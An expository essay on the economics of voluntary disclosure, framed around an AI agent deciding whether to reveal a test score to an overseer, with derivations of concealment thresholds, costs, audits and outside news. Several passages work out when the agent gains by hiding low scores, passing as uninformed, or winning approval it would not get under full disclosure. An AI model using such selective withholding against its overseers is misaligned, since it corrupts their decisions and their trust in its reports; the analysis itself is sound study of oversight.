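# When truthful senders can profit from withholding information

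## Why a truthful sender is expected to reveal everything

The theory of voluntary disclosure is the part of game theory about people who can withhold what they know but cannot lie about it. Economists developed it around 1980 with sellers and companies in mind. A firm knows how good its product is, the buyer does not, and the law punishes false claims without requiring the firm to disclose anything. The best-known result is that the firm will reveal its quality anyway. Buyers assume that a silent firm has the worst product, so every firm with a better one gains by revealing it. The standard sources are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Economists call this process unraveling, a term that *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces to a 1978 paper by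 Viscusi on labour markets.

Dranove and Jin also point to many markets in which sellers disclose only part of what they know. Restaurants, for example, usually did not post their hygiene reports until regulators required it. Knowing how the argument for full disclosure works helps explain why, because in each known exception one of the argument's assumptions fails.

### Players, evidence and equilibrium

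The sender holds information and makes a report to the receiver, who acts on it. An overseer is a receiver who supervises the sender. The sender's type is whatever the sender privately knows, including whether it knows anything. Verifiable evidence is information the sender can show or withhold but cannot fabricate, such as the weight of a diamond. A truthful sender never asserts anything false but may leave facts out.

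That is a weak standard of honesty. Grossman counts a seller as truthful even for saying nothing, or for saying that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce. Only a false claim, such as that it weighs two ounces, would break the rule. In Milgrom's mathematical version, a report is a set of possible values that must include the true one. The most precise report contains only the true value, and silence is equivalent to reporting the whole range.

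Games with this rule are called persuasion games. *Strategic Accounting Disclosure* (Stocken, 2012) places them at one end of a continuum and "cheap talk", where the sender can mislead without penalty, at the other. In the games between them, the sender can misreport but incurs a penalty for it.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing behaviour, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence) wherever it applies. In Milgrom's game between a salesman and a buyer, the salesman makes whichever truthful report sells the most, and the buyer purchases the quantity that is best for her, given what she concludes from the report. Her conclusions must match the facts that lead the salesman to make that report.

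In this report's running example, an AI agent knows its score x on a test, a number between 0 and 1. The overseer considers every value of x equally likely, so before any report the expected score is 0.5. The agent can show its score or stay silent, but it cannot alter the score. The overseer's trust equals the expected score given everything the overseer has seen, and the agent's payoff equals that trust. The agent "wants" trust only in the sense that it picks the report with the highest payoff.

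### How silence unravels

Suppose the agent stays silent whatever its score. Silence then carries no information, and the silence value, meaning the receiver's estimate after no disclosure, is 0.5. Any agent with a score above 0.5 can do better by disclosing it. Once those agents disclose, only agents with scores between 0 and 0.5 stay silent, and their scores average 0.25. An agent with a score of 0.4, which gained from silence when the silence value was 0.5, now does better by disclosing, as does any other agent above 0.25. The silence value drops to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and after ten rounds it is below 0.0005.

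These rounds are steps in reasoning, and the agent reports only once. To find where the reasoning ends, let s be the silence value. The agent discloses every score above s, so the undisclosed scores lie between 0 and s and average s/2. By Bayes' rule, s must equal that average, and s = s/2 only when s = 0. The agent therefore discloses every score above zero.

The argument does not depend on the uniform distribution, which only makes the arithmetic easier. If any group of types with different scores stays silent, the receiver values all of them at the group's average. The best types in the group score above that average, and they can leave the group by showing their evidence.

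Being vague doesn't help the sender either. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold from zero to 100 apples. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, an agent that reports a score of "at least 0.6" gets a trust of 0.6. In this reasoning, called skeptical inference, the receiver assumes the worst facts consistent with what the sender has disclosed.

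If every type discloses, the receiver never observes silence, or observes it only from an agent at exactly zero, so Bayes' rule can't determine what the receiver should infer from it. The receiver's harsh reading of silence therefore needs another justification. Grossman argues that buyers need no experience with the seller, because they can work out that only the worst seller would find it profitable to say nothing. Milgrom has to exclude some odd equilibria to reach full disclosure. In one, the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman makes only uninformative ones. Neither gains by deviating, but the buyer would have to disregard even precise, relevant proof. Milgrom rules this equilibrium out by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest after any report. The problem is harder to dismiss in richer disclosure models, where, as *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes, partial revelation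 typically brings many equilibria that differ in how the receiver interprets messages nobody sends.

### Who gains when a sender withholds

"Profitable withholding" can mean that a particular type of sender gets more by staying silent than by showing its evidence. It can also mean that senders gain on average, across all the types they might be, compared with a world in which everyone shows everything. The second condition is much harder to satisfy.

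Suppose agents with scores above 0.4 disclose and the rest stay silent. The silence value is then 0.2, so an agent with a score of 0.05 gains 0.15 in trust by staying silent, while an agent with a score of 0.35 loses 0.15. Silence occurs 40% of the time at a trust of 0.2, which contributes 0.08 to average trust. Disclosure occurs 60% of the time at an average trust of 0.7, which contributes 0.42. Average trust is therefore 0.5, the same as under full disclosure.

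The match is no accident. For any pattern of disclosure and silence,

average trust = P(silence) × E[x | silence] + P(disclosure) × E[x | disclosure] = E[x],

where P is a probability and E an expected value. A Bayesian receiver who understands the sender's strategy sets trust after silence equal to the true average of the silent scores, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Concealment can move trust from one type to another, but it cannot raise the total. If the payoff equals trust, the average gain from withholding is zero. (Money saved by not paying for disclosure is a separate matter.)

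Milgrom's proof of full disclosure relies on this identity. Since disclosure is free, no type will accept less than it would get by revealing everything, so no type loses relative to full disclosure. Gains and losses sum to zero, so no type gains either. In the example, the agent with 0.35 would lose by staying silent alongside the agent with 0.05, so it discloses and the arrangement breaks down. For a type to gain from silence when payoff equals trust, some other type must lose from it and be unable to disclose or find disclosure too costly.

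The freedom to withhold can even leave the sender worse off. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study an agent who picks a project and then, with probability q, obtains evidence of how it turned out. One project yields 4 for certain. The other yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, for an average of 3. The observer sees neither the choice of project nor whether the agent has evidence, and the agent's payoff is the observer's expectation of the outcome. By the identity, the agent averages 4 in any equilibrium with the safe project and 3 in any equilibrium with the risky one, so it would like to commit to the safe one, but it can't. If the observer expects the safe project, silence gives the agent 4, so an agent who secretly switches can hide a 0 and show a 6, for an average of 4 + q. The observer anticipates the switch, and when q is at most one half, the only equilibrium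 has the agent choosing the risky project and averaging 3.

Withholding information can raise agents' average payoff when that payoff is not proportional to trust. Suppose the overseer approves an agent if its expected score is at least 0.6 and rejects it otherwise, and the agent's payoff is 1 if approved and 0 if rejected. Under full disclosure, the overseer approves 40% of agents. Now suppose every agent with a score of at least 0.2 reports only "at least 0.2". The scores in this group average 0.6, so the overseer approves them all, and the approval rate rises to 80%. Agents below 0.2 cannot truthfully make the same report, and agents with high scores have no reason to reveal more because approval already gives them the maximum payoff. Average trust is still 0.5, because the approved 80% have a trust of 0.6 and the remaining 20% average 0.1. But the overseer is worse off. If approving an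 agent with score x is worth x − 0.6, the average value of the overseer's decisions falls from 0.08 under full disclosure to zero.

Full disclosure is still an equilibrium of this approval game, but no longer the only one. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) make the general point that unraveling in the 1981 papers relies on a receiver who can finely adjust their response, such as a buyer choosing how much to buy. If the buyer can only buy or not buy, good types may not mind sending the same report as worse ones.

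*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the best-known case of the same arithmetic. A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully informative investigation leads to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor can instead design an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, each time believing that the probability of guilt is exactly one half. The average belief is still 30%. The prosecutor must report the full result, so the gain comes from choosing the investigation beforehand, not from withholding evidence afterwards. Bayes' rule fixes the average belief but doesn't otherwise restrict how beliefs are spread, and this principle also applies to withholding.

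The other way senders can gain on average is if the receiver is credulous. If the overseer always keeps trust at 0.5 after silence, agents below 0.5 stay silent and get 0.5, while agents above it disclose and average 0.75. Average trust is then 0.625, and the extra 0.125 comes entirely from the overseer's mistake.

### What the argument takes for granted

Grossman drew a policy conclusion from unraveling: where disclosure is free, a law against lying is enough, and a further law that compels disclosure adds nothing useful. He also advised readers to view this conclusion with "extreme caution" once disclosure has a cost. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, some of which concern only competition between sellers. For a sender that reports to an overseer, the ones that matter are these:

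- The receiver knows that the sender is informed. Otherwise silence may come from a sender with nothing to show, and the worst-case reading is no longer justified.
- Disclosure is free. When the silence value is 0.125, an agent with a score of 0.13 gains only 0.005 by disclosing, and a very small cost is enough to stop it.
- The sender can show all its evidence, and the receiver can tell if something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
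- Every type wants to look better, and there is a single scale on which "better" has a meaning. With several attributes, the worst facts consistent with silence may not be well defined.
- The receiver knows the direction of the sender's bias. Without that, the receiver cannot tell which facts the sender would want to hide.
- There is one audience and one moment, so the sender need not weigh one listener's reaction against another's or wait for a better time to speak.
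- The receiver actually draws the skeptical inference. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, many receivers were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback.

Another assumption, usually unstated, is that the receiver has no private information about the sender. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) consider a sender of uniformly distributed quality who can prove only that it meets some standard, say 0.4. The receiver also has a rough hint of the sender's quality, which is more often favourable for better senders. If nobody discloses, a sender who just meets the standard can expect an estimate of about 0.47, and better senders can expect more. If a sender does disclose, the receiver assumes it only just meets the standard and estimates 0.4. Silence by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, because disclosing good news would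 lower the estimate a sender can expect. The effect disappears if the standard is above 0.5 or if the available grades are fine enough. It does not arise in the running example, because the agent can show its exact score, which is the limiting case of fine grades.

Some of the listed assumptions are more closely related than they appear. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats a sender without evidence as a sender with an infinite disclosure cost. The receiver's uncertainty about whether the sender has evidence can then be treated as uncertainty about a cost that only the sender observes.

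## When the receiver cannot tell ignorance from concealment

Receivers cannot safely assume the worst about a silent sender who may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of his answers, that investors do not know whether the manager is informed, became a standard model. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed it further. In equilibrium, an informed manager reveals good news and withholds bad news, even though disclosure is free.

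### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the agent in the running example has no score with probability q, perhaps because the test crashed, and cannot prove that it has none. With probability 1 − q, it has a score and can show it or stay silent. The overseer knows q but not which case applies.

Full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. If every agent with a score showed it, only agents without one would stay silent, so the receiver would treat silence as a score of 0.5, their expected score. An agent with a score of 0.2 would then do better by staying silent. Silence by everyone is not an equilibrium either, because an agent with a score of 0.9 would rather show it. So there is a threshold t between the lowest and highest scores, and agents disclose scores above it and withhold scores below it. Smith derives this threshold in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

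Let m be the mean score, f the density of scores and F(x) the probability that a score is below x. The silent agents are those without a score, who make up a fraction q of all agents and have an expected score of m, and those with scores below t, who make up a fraction (1 − q)F(t). The silence value is the average over both groups:

silence value = [q × m + (1 − q) × ∫₀ᵗ x f(x) dx] / [q + (1 − q) × F(t)].

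An agent whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between showing it, which earns t, and staying silent, which earns the silence value. The two must therefore be equal. Integration by parts turns ∫₀ᵗ x f(x) dx into tF(t) − ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx, and after multiplying out, the terms in tF(t) cancel. What remains is Jung and Kwon's condition:

q(m − t) = (1 − q) × ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx.

The left side is the total trust that agents without a score lose because the overseer values them at t instead of m. The right side is the total trust that concealing agents gain because the overseer values them at t instead of their true scores. The condition therefore restates the accounting identity that gains and losses from withholding cancel. As t rises from 0 to m, the left side falls to zero while the right side rises from zero, so the two are equal at exactly one threshold, which lies below the mean.

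For uniform scores, m is 0.5 and the integral is t²/2. The condition becomes a quadratic equation whose positive solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q).

| Chance of ignorance (q) | Disclosure threshold (t) | How often the overseer sees silence | Share of silent agents hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

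Because of the square root, a small chance of ignorance lets agents hide a much larger share of scores. A 1% chance lets them hide the worst 9%, and a chance of one in ten thousand lets them hide the worst 1%. When t is small, each agent without a score loses almost 0.5 in trust, while each concealing agent gains only t/2 on average. The losses of a few ignorant agents can therefore offset the gains of many concealing ones. Setting the total loss, q × 0.5, equal to the total gain, t × t/2, gives t = √q, which is close to the exact answer when q is small.

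The pattern holds for other distributions, though the numbers change. Suppose low scores are rarer, so that the probability of a score below x is x². If there is a 1% chance that the sender is ignorant, a sender who knows the score hides it whenever it is below about 0.24, which covers the worst 5.5% of scores.

The difficulty of the test does not affect how many agents conceal their scores, provided that both sides know how hard it is. Suppose a harder test produces scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. With q = 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.2, but a third of the agents with scores still stay silent. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, prove this for public news that arrives before the sender has anything to disclose and that only shifts or rescales the distribution. Bad news lowers the threshold, which encourages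 disclosure, but it lowers the likely scores in the same proportion.

This result holds only if the receiver reads the evidence accurately. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) adds noise to the receiver's reading, and the probability of disclosure then does depend on how uncertain the underlying value is. The noise also tends to lower the disclosure threshold. A plausible reason is that a receiver who cannot read a disclosed score exactly gives a sender near the threshold some of the credit due to senders with higher scores.

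### Who pays for concealment

When a quarter of agents have no score (q = 0.25), each of them gets a trust of 0.33, which is 0.17 less than the 0.5 it would get if the overseer knew it had no score. Agents who conceal their scores also get 0.33, but their scores average 0.17, so they gain 0.17 on average. They make up another quarter of all agents, so their total gain equals the total loss of the agents without scores. Agents with scores above 0.33 show them and neither gain nor lose.

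The rarer ignorance is, the less the overseer trusts agents who really are ignorant. At q = 0.01, an ignorant agent gets a trust of 0.09, because nine out of ten silent agents are hiding something. This trust approaches zero as q does. The overseer's inference is correct on average but badly wrong about the ignorant agent, which has no way to correct it.

A partial audit can reduce total concealment while leading the agents it misses to conceal more. Acharya and colleagues allow for some of the sender's information to come out whatever the sender does. They show that the threshold depends only on the ratio of privately informed senders to uninformed ones. Suppose a quarter of agents have no score and a monitor publishes two thirds of the scores that exist. A quarter of all agents then hold a score that only they know, and another quarter have none. For the agents who can still choose whether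 to disclose, this is the same as q = 0.5, so the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.41. Total concealment falls from 25% of agents to about 10%, even though the agents the monitor misses are more likely to conceal than before. The agents without a score benefit because the trust placed in them also rises to 0.41.

All these calculations assume that the overseer knows q. Suppose the overseer believes that q is 0.25 when it is really 0.01. It treats silent agents as if they scored 0.33, so agents with lower scores stay silent, but the true average score of silent agents is only about 0.18. Agents stay silent 34% of the time, and the overseer's mistake raises average trust from 0.5 to about 0.55. A sender therefore benefits from appearing to be poorly informed. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) describes a two-period model by Grubb (2011) in which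 the sender tries to build a reputation for rarely acquiring information, because later silence will then look more innocent.

### When silence is good enough

With an accurate value of q and a payoff equal to trust, the average gain from concealment is still zero. It can be positive if the overseer makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the overseer approves any agent with an expected score of at least 0.3, and q = 0.25. If agents withhold all scores below 0.3, the silence value is

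(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.15) / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 0.334.

That is above the bar, so the overseer approves every silent agent, including every agent with a failing score. If agents had to show any score they had, the overseer would approve only the 52.5% with passing scores and the 25% with no score, or 77.5% in total. Letting agents withhold their scores raises the approval rate to 100%.

This leaves the overseer worse off, though it is still making the best decision it can. If approving an agent with score x is worth x − 0.3, the average value of its decisions falls from 0.234 to 0.2. Rejecting all silent agents would lower it further, to 0.184, because the overseer would turn away the agents without a score along with the failures.

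No other pattern of disclosure could make silence look bad enough to reject, because the equilibrium silence value is the lowest that any disclosure rule can produce, whether or not the rule is a threshold. Later papers call this result, from Acharya and colleagues, the minimum principle. With q = 0.25, the silence value is 0.5 if agents show every score, 0.35 if they withhold scores below 0.2, and 0.333 at the equilibrium threshold. It rises to 0.35 if they withhold scores below 0.5, and to 0.5 if they never disclose.

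The proof starts with the average score of any group of silent agents. Removing an agent whose known score is above that average lowers it, and so does adding an agent whose score is below it. The average is therefore lowest when the agents hiding a score are exactly those whose known scores are below it. This is also the condition for equilibrium, since those are the agents who prefer silence.

Acharya and colleagues present this as a generalisation of the worst-case reading of silence. The worst case is the worst type when the sender certainly has evidence, but when the sender may have none, it is a mixture that must include ignorant senders, which sets a minimum value for silence. An overseer who knows q but not which scores agents choose to hide would still be wrong to value silence below that minimum.

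In the approval example, the overseer approves silent agents in every equilibrium because the floor of 0.333 exceeds the bar of 0.3. The same is true at this bar for any q above about 0.18.

A higher bar can reverse who benefits. Suppose the bar is 0.4 and q is still 0.25. If agents with scores of at least 0.4 disclose and the rest stay silent, the silence value is 0.336, so the overseer rejects silent agents. It approves only 45% of agents, compared with 70% if agents had to show any score they had. The difference is the 25% of agents without a score, whom the overseer would approve if it could identify them. The option to withhold therefore hurts senders on average and doesn't help the agents who conceal their scores. In another equilibrium, every agent stays silent and the overseer approves them all because their average value is 0.5, but even a slight reward for proving a high score would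 break this equilibrium.

Senders may also choose what kind of evidence to look for. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2023) studies a sender who designs a test of a project's quality to persuade a receiver to accept the project. The test produces evidence only some of the time, and the sender can pretend that it produced none. If the test is unreliable enough, the sender's best choice is a pass/fail test that reveals only whether quality is above a cutoff, presumably in part because the sender would hide any finer detail about low quality. As the test becomes more reliable, the cutoff steadily rises or steadily falls, depending on whether the sender acquires the evidence openly or covertly.

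### What an outside source changes

Jung and Kwon note that earlier concealment can be exposed when the receiver hears about the facts from someone else. If investors independently learn bad news and the manager then shows that things are less bad than they fear, the manager must have been withholding. In the running example with q = 0.25, an agent with a score of 0.25 stays silent. If the overseer unexpectedly learns that the score, if there is one, cannot exceed 0.3, the silence value falls from 0.33 to 0.1. The agent now does better by showing its 0.25, which reveals that it had a score all along.

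Outside information is often less reliable than that. In the model by Frenkel and colleagues, the receiver sees a public report, or "news", after the sender has decided whether to disclose. If the sender has no information, the news is noise, since there was nothing to find out. If the sender is informed, the news is exact with probability p and noise otherwise. The noise has the same distribution as the real values, so the receiver cannot tell from the content of the news whether it is true. Frenkel and colleagues think this fits information that originates inside a firm, such as accounting data or clinical trial results.

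No single threshold can be an equilibrium here. To see why, suppose that q = 0.25, p = 0.5, and agents disclose scores above 0.35 and withhold the rest. If an agent stays silent and the news puts its score slightly above 0.35, the overseer concludes that the news is false, because an agent with that score would have disclosed it. False news is more common when the agent has no score, so the overseer also thinks it more likely that the agent is ignorant, and the overseer's trust is about 0.388. If the news instead puts the score slightly below 0.35, the news could be true, and trust is only about 0.369.

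An agent just above the threshold therefore expects more from silence than an agent just below it. With these numbers, an agent whose score is barely above 0.35 expects about 0.37 from silence, so it will not disclose. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the expected payoff from silence jumps upwards wherever the threshold lies. Either the agents just above it want to stay silent or those just below it want to disclose.

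The equilibrium has two thresholds instead. Agents below the lower one never disclose, agents above the upper one always do, and those in between randomise, with better scores more likely to be shown. Because of this randomising, the overseer's trust changes gradually rather than jumping. The higher the score in the news, the less likely the news is to be true if the agent stays silent. Agents in the middle range expect to do equally well whether they stay silent or show their scores.

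For q = 0.25 and p = 0.5, the thresholds are about 0.363 and 0.369. Frenkel and colleagues suggest that randomising might help explain why disclosure varies more between firms and over time than differences in circumstances seem to justify. In this example it would explain very little, because the range between the thresholds is so narrow. News has a larger effect on the amount of disclosure. Without news the threshold would be 0.333, so news leads some agents to conceal scores they would otherwise have shown. Frenkel and colleagues prove that this "crowding out" happens for any distribution. If p = 1, so that news is false only when the sender is uninformed, the threshold rises to the mean, 0.5.

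The receiver doesn't necessarily know less overall when the sender discloses less, because the receiver also has the news. Agents without a score also do somewhat better. Their average trust rises from 0.333 to about 0.351, because news that turns out to be false counts as evidence of their ignorance.

If the agent sees the news before deciding, it knows exactly what it will get for staying silent and goes back to using a single threshold that depends on the news. With the same q and p, the threshold is about 0.24 after news of a score of 0.1. Better news raises it, but only up to about 0.39. Beyond that point, the overseer takes silence after good news as proof that the news is false, so even better news doesn't raise the threshold further.

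The two-threshold result also depends on the link between the quality of the news and the sender's knowledge. If news is equally likely to be true whether or not the sender is informed, false news no longer suggests that the sender is ignorant. The expected payoff from silence then jumps down at the threshold instead of up, so agents just above it prefer to disclose, and an equilibrium with a single threshold exists again. The two-threshold result still holds with a weaker link, provided the link is strong enough. A leak from inside the organisation would usually meet this condition, but a report from an outsider's independent investigation would not.

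### Could the sender prove its ignorance?

Unraveling fails because the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. Both conditions matter. If ignorant senders could prove their ignorance, they would, because they would get 0.5 instead of the t they get from silence. Silence would then come only from informed senders, and unraveling would start again. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same two conditions in several other models, including ones in which the sender may hold many pieces of evidence instead of one or none.

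The objection is correct, but ignorant agents would need proof almost every time for concealment to nearly disappear. Suppose q = 0.25 and 90% of agents without a score can prove it. The other 10% are 2.5% of all agents, or about 3% of those who can't prove ignorance. The threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.15, so agents still hide the worst 15% of scores. To bring it below 0.05, more than 99% of ignorant agents would need proof. When few of the agents without proof are ignorant, the threshold is roughly the square root of their share, so even a small share lets other agents hide many low scores.

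Ignorance is also harder to prove than a score. A sender can prove a score by showing the test result, but having no result to show doesn't prove ignorance, because a sender with a bad score could be hiding it. Convincing proof must be something that such a sender could not produce, such as a complete record of all tests, maintained by someone else. A record showing that an official test never ran would not be enough if the sender could have run the same test privately.

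Even if ignorant senders could always prove their ignorance, some senders would still be silent for innocent reasons. Smith points out that the senders who never disclose can include managers who know the facts but cannot credibly convey them, and managers who don't care about the share price. Neither could prove that they know nothing, since that would be false. Senders who are concealing information can therefore be mistaken for these managers, just as they can be mistaken for ignorant ones.

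Smith raises a different objection, that managers in many settings plainly do have the information. A firm could hardly know nothing worthwhile about its own earnings, for example, so the model fits earnings forecasts poorly. It suits drug trials better, because their results are verifiable, matter a great deal to the value of the firm, and arrive at times that investors can't predict. Even slight doubts among investors about whether a manager has the information weaken the objection, since at q = 0.01 informed senders hide 9% of scores. But slight doubts cannot explain why a firm with an average result would stay silent, because the threshold is always below the mean, and far below it when q is small.

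The model also does not explain well why some firms volunteer very bad news. It does allow for mildly bad news. At q = 0.25, a quarter of disclosed scores are below the average of 0.5, but none is below 0.33. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which estimated voluntary disclosure models on real data and found that they could not account for how often managers issue unfavorable forecasts. Smith suggests that these managers may want a reputation for openness or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet, and the basic model leaves out both motives. Smith considers a cost of disclosure the more likely explanation when the sender clearly has the information and still says nothing.

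## When disclosure is costly

A sender may have to pay for an audit, work to produce proof, or suffer damage once the facts are out. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows, which can happen when a rival reads the report. An instruction to keep something confidential could have a similar effect for an AI agent.

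The standard model comes from Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 paper by Verrecchia. In this model, everyone knows that the sender has evidence and how much it costs to disclose.

### Where unraveling stops

Suppose the agent in the running example always has a score but pays c, measured in units of trust, to show it. Disclosing a score of x now earns x − c. At the disclosure threshold t, this must equal the silence value, which is the average of the scores below t:

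t − c = E[x | x < t].

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the right side is t/2, so t = 2c. At a disclosure cost of 0.1, the lowest-scoring 20% of agents stay silent, and the silence value is 0.1.

The reasoning starts as it did without a cost. If everyone stays silent, the silence value is 0.5, so agents above 0.6 gain from disclosing even after the cost. The remaining scores average 0.3, so agents above 0.4 disclose too. That lowers the average to 0.2, so agents above 0.3 disclose as well. The steps keep shrinking, and the process stops at 0.2, because an agent just below that score would gain less than 0.1 in trust by disclosing, which does not cover the cost.

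A high enough disclosure cost can lead even senders with above-average scores to withhold them. At c = 0.3, the threshold for disclosure is 0.6, which is above the average score, and at c = 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. Doubt about whether the sender has evidence, by contrast, can never raise the threshold above the average.

### Senders lose as a group

Average trust is still 0.5, because the receiver's estimates are right on average. But 80% of agents disclose, which lowers each one's payoff by 0.1, so the average payoff falls to 0.42. Every silent agent still prefers silence. For example, an agent with a score of 0.15 gets 0.1 by staying silent and would get only 0.05 by disclosing.

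Smith points out that the firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, which in the example would be worth 0.5 on average. But once agents know their scores, those above 0.6 do better by disclosing, and each one who does lowers the silence value for the rest. Forcing everyone to disclose would be even worse, with an average payoff of 0.4.

Lowering the cost of disclosure does not always help senders. The average loss is c(1 − 2c), where c is the cost and 1 − 2c is the share of senders who disclose. Cutting the cost from 0.4 to 0.25 raises the average loss from 0.08 to 0.125, because the share who disclose rises from 20% to 50%.

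Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. In the running example, paying 0.4 to every silent agent would raise the effective cost of disclosure to 0.5, and no agent would disclose. Jovanovic reached this conclusion even for information that has more than private value, but warned that it seems to depend on the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality. Smith adds that proprietary costs may not be a loss to society, since disclosure can benefit others.

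People disclose less than the model predicts. In *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) put participants in groups of six "workers", who could pay 100 units to reveal their productivity. Those who didn't reveal it earned the average productivity of all the workers who stayed silent, so the experiment tested senders' reasoning without relying on human receivers.

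In one market the workers' productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607, and all but the least productive worker should have revealed theirs. With neutral wording, participants revealed 62% of the time instead of the predicted 83%. The worker with 448 did so only 35% of the time. Revealing earns that worker 348, while staying silent earns 324 if only the lowest worker is also silent. But if the worker with 510 stays silent too, staying silent earns 386. The worker with 448 therefore has to predict what more productive workers will do, and they have to predict what others will do. When the instructions described productivity as health status and disclosure as buying a health certificate, the overall revelation rate fell to 53%.

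### Cost and ignorance together

A sender may face a cost and also be able to pass for ignorant. For a sender who has no evidence with probability q and otherwise pays c to show it, Bertomeu and colleagues give the condition

q(m − t + c) = (1 − q) × [∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx − c × F(t)],

where m is again the mean score and F(x) the probability of a score below x. This is Jung and Kwon's condition with the silence value at t − c instead of t. As before, the left side is the trust that agents without a score lose, and the right side is what concealing agents gain. Setting c to zero restores Jung and Kwon's equation, and setting q to zero gives the cost model.

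For uniform scores with q = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the condition becomes 1.5t² + 0.7t − 0.6 = 0, and the threshold is about 0.44. Doubt alone gives 0.33 and the cost alone gives 0.20, so the combined effect is less than the sum. A cost of 0.1 alone raises the threshold by twice its size, because each additional silent agent raises the silence value and makes silence attractive to others. In the model with doubt, the silence value is at its minimum in equilibrium, so a few more silent agents barely change it, and adding the cost raises the threshold by little more than the cost itself.

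Doubt about whether an agent has a score also reduces total spending on disclosure. Only 42% of all agents pay to disclose, and the average payoff is 0.46, compared with 0.42 when everyone is known to have a score. Agents without a score gain slightly from the disclosure cost because it keeps some agents with middling scores silent, which raises the silence value from 0.333 to 0.341.

### One private cost for both frictions

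Bertomeu and colleagues object that this equation puts two frictions side by side without explaining what they share. In their own theory, each sender has a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. It may vary at random or depend on the facts. A sender discloses if its value minus its cost is at least the silence value, so the equilibrium condition is

silence value = E[x | x − cost < silence value].

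If the cost has a single known value, the model is Jovanovic and Verrecchia's. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the model is Dye's from 1985, in which receivers are unsure whether the sender has evidence, and the cost is infinite for senders who have none. A negative cost represents a benefit from disclosure or a penalty for silence. The same equation describes Akerlof's market for lemons, in which owners of good used cars keep them because buyers will pay only an average price. Keeping the car corresponds to disclosure because it gives the owner a payoff that depends on the car's true quality.

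In a case between these extremes, half of agents can disclose for free, the other half must pay 0.2, and the overseer cannot tell which are which. The silence value is then about 0.14. Agents with free disclosure show scores above 0.14, while the others show only scores above 0.34. Because there is no single cutoff, one agent may reveal a 0.2 while another hides a 0.3. About 24% of agents stay silent, compared with 20% when everyone pays the average cost of 0.1. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that when costs are normally distributed, more uncertainty about the cost reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large.

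### Full disclosure at a positive cost

A positive cost does not always prevent unraveling. If the lowest possible value is zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when no sender's cost exceeds its value. A fixed cost of 0.1 violates this condition because senders with values below 0.1 would get a negative payoff from disclosing. A cost equal to 20% of the sender's value satisfies it. If senders below some threshold t stayed silent, they would be valued at 0.5t, but the sender at the threshold could get 0.8t by disclosing. This case matters because, as Smith notes, critics of the fixed-cost model often ask why the cost should not depend on the firm's value.

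Very bad outcomes can have the same effect if they are common enough. When scores are uniform, the gap between a threshold score t and the average score below it is t/2, which shrinks to zero at the bottom of the range, so any positive cost stops the unraveling somewhere. Bertomeu and colleagues contrast this with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In their example with a mean of zero, the gap is exactly 1 at every threshold below the mean and larger above it. If disclosure costs less than 1, or about 70% of a standard deviation, the best silent sender gains by paying to disclose, however low the threshold.

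One surprising route to full disclosure is to let senders spend money publicly without proving anything. The receiver sees the evidence if a sender spends at least its disclosure cost, and otherwise sees only the amount spent. Suppose proof costs 0.1. Agents with scores above 0.1 buy it, and an agent with a score of 0.06 spends 0.06. The overseer infers the score from the spending, so this agent gets a trust of 0.06 and a net payoff of zero. It can't do better, since proof would leave it with −0.04. The overseer learns every score, but the agents' average payoff is only 0.405.

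The same device works when the sender may not have a score. Senders without one spend 0.5, their expected score, and also end up with nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would naturally settle on this arrangement, because it can leave senders who cannot profitably prove their value with no payoff.

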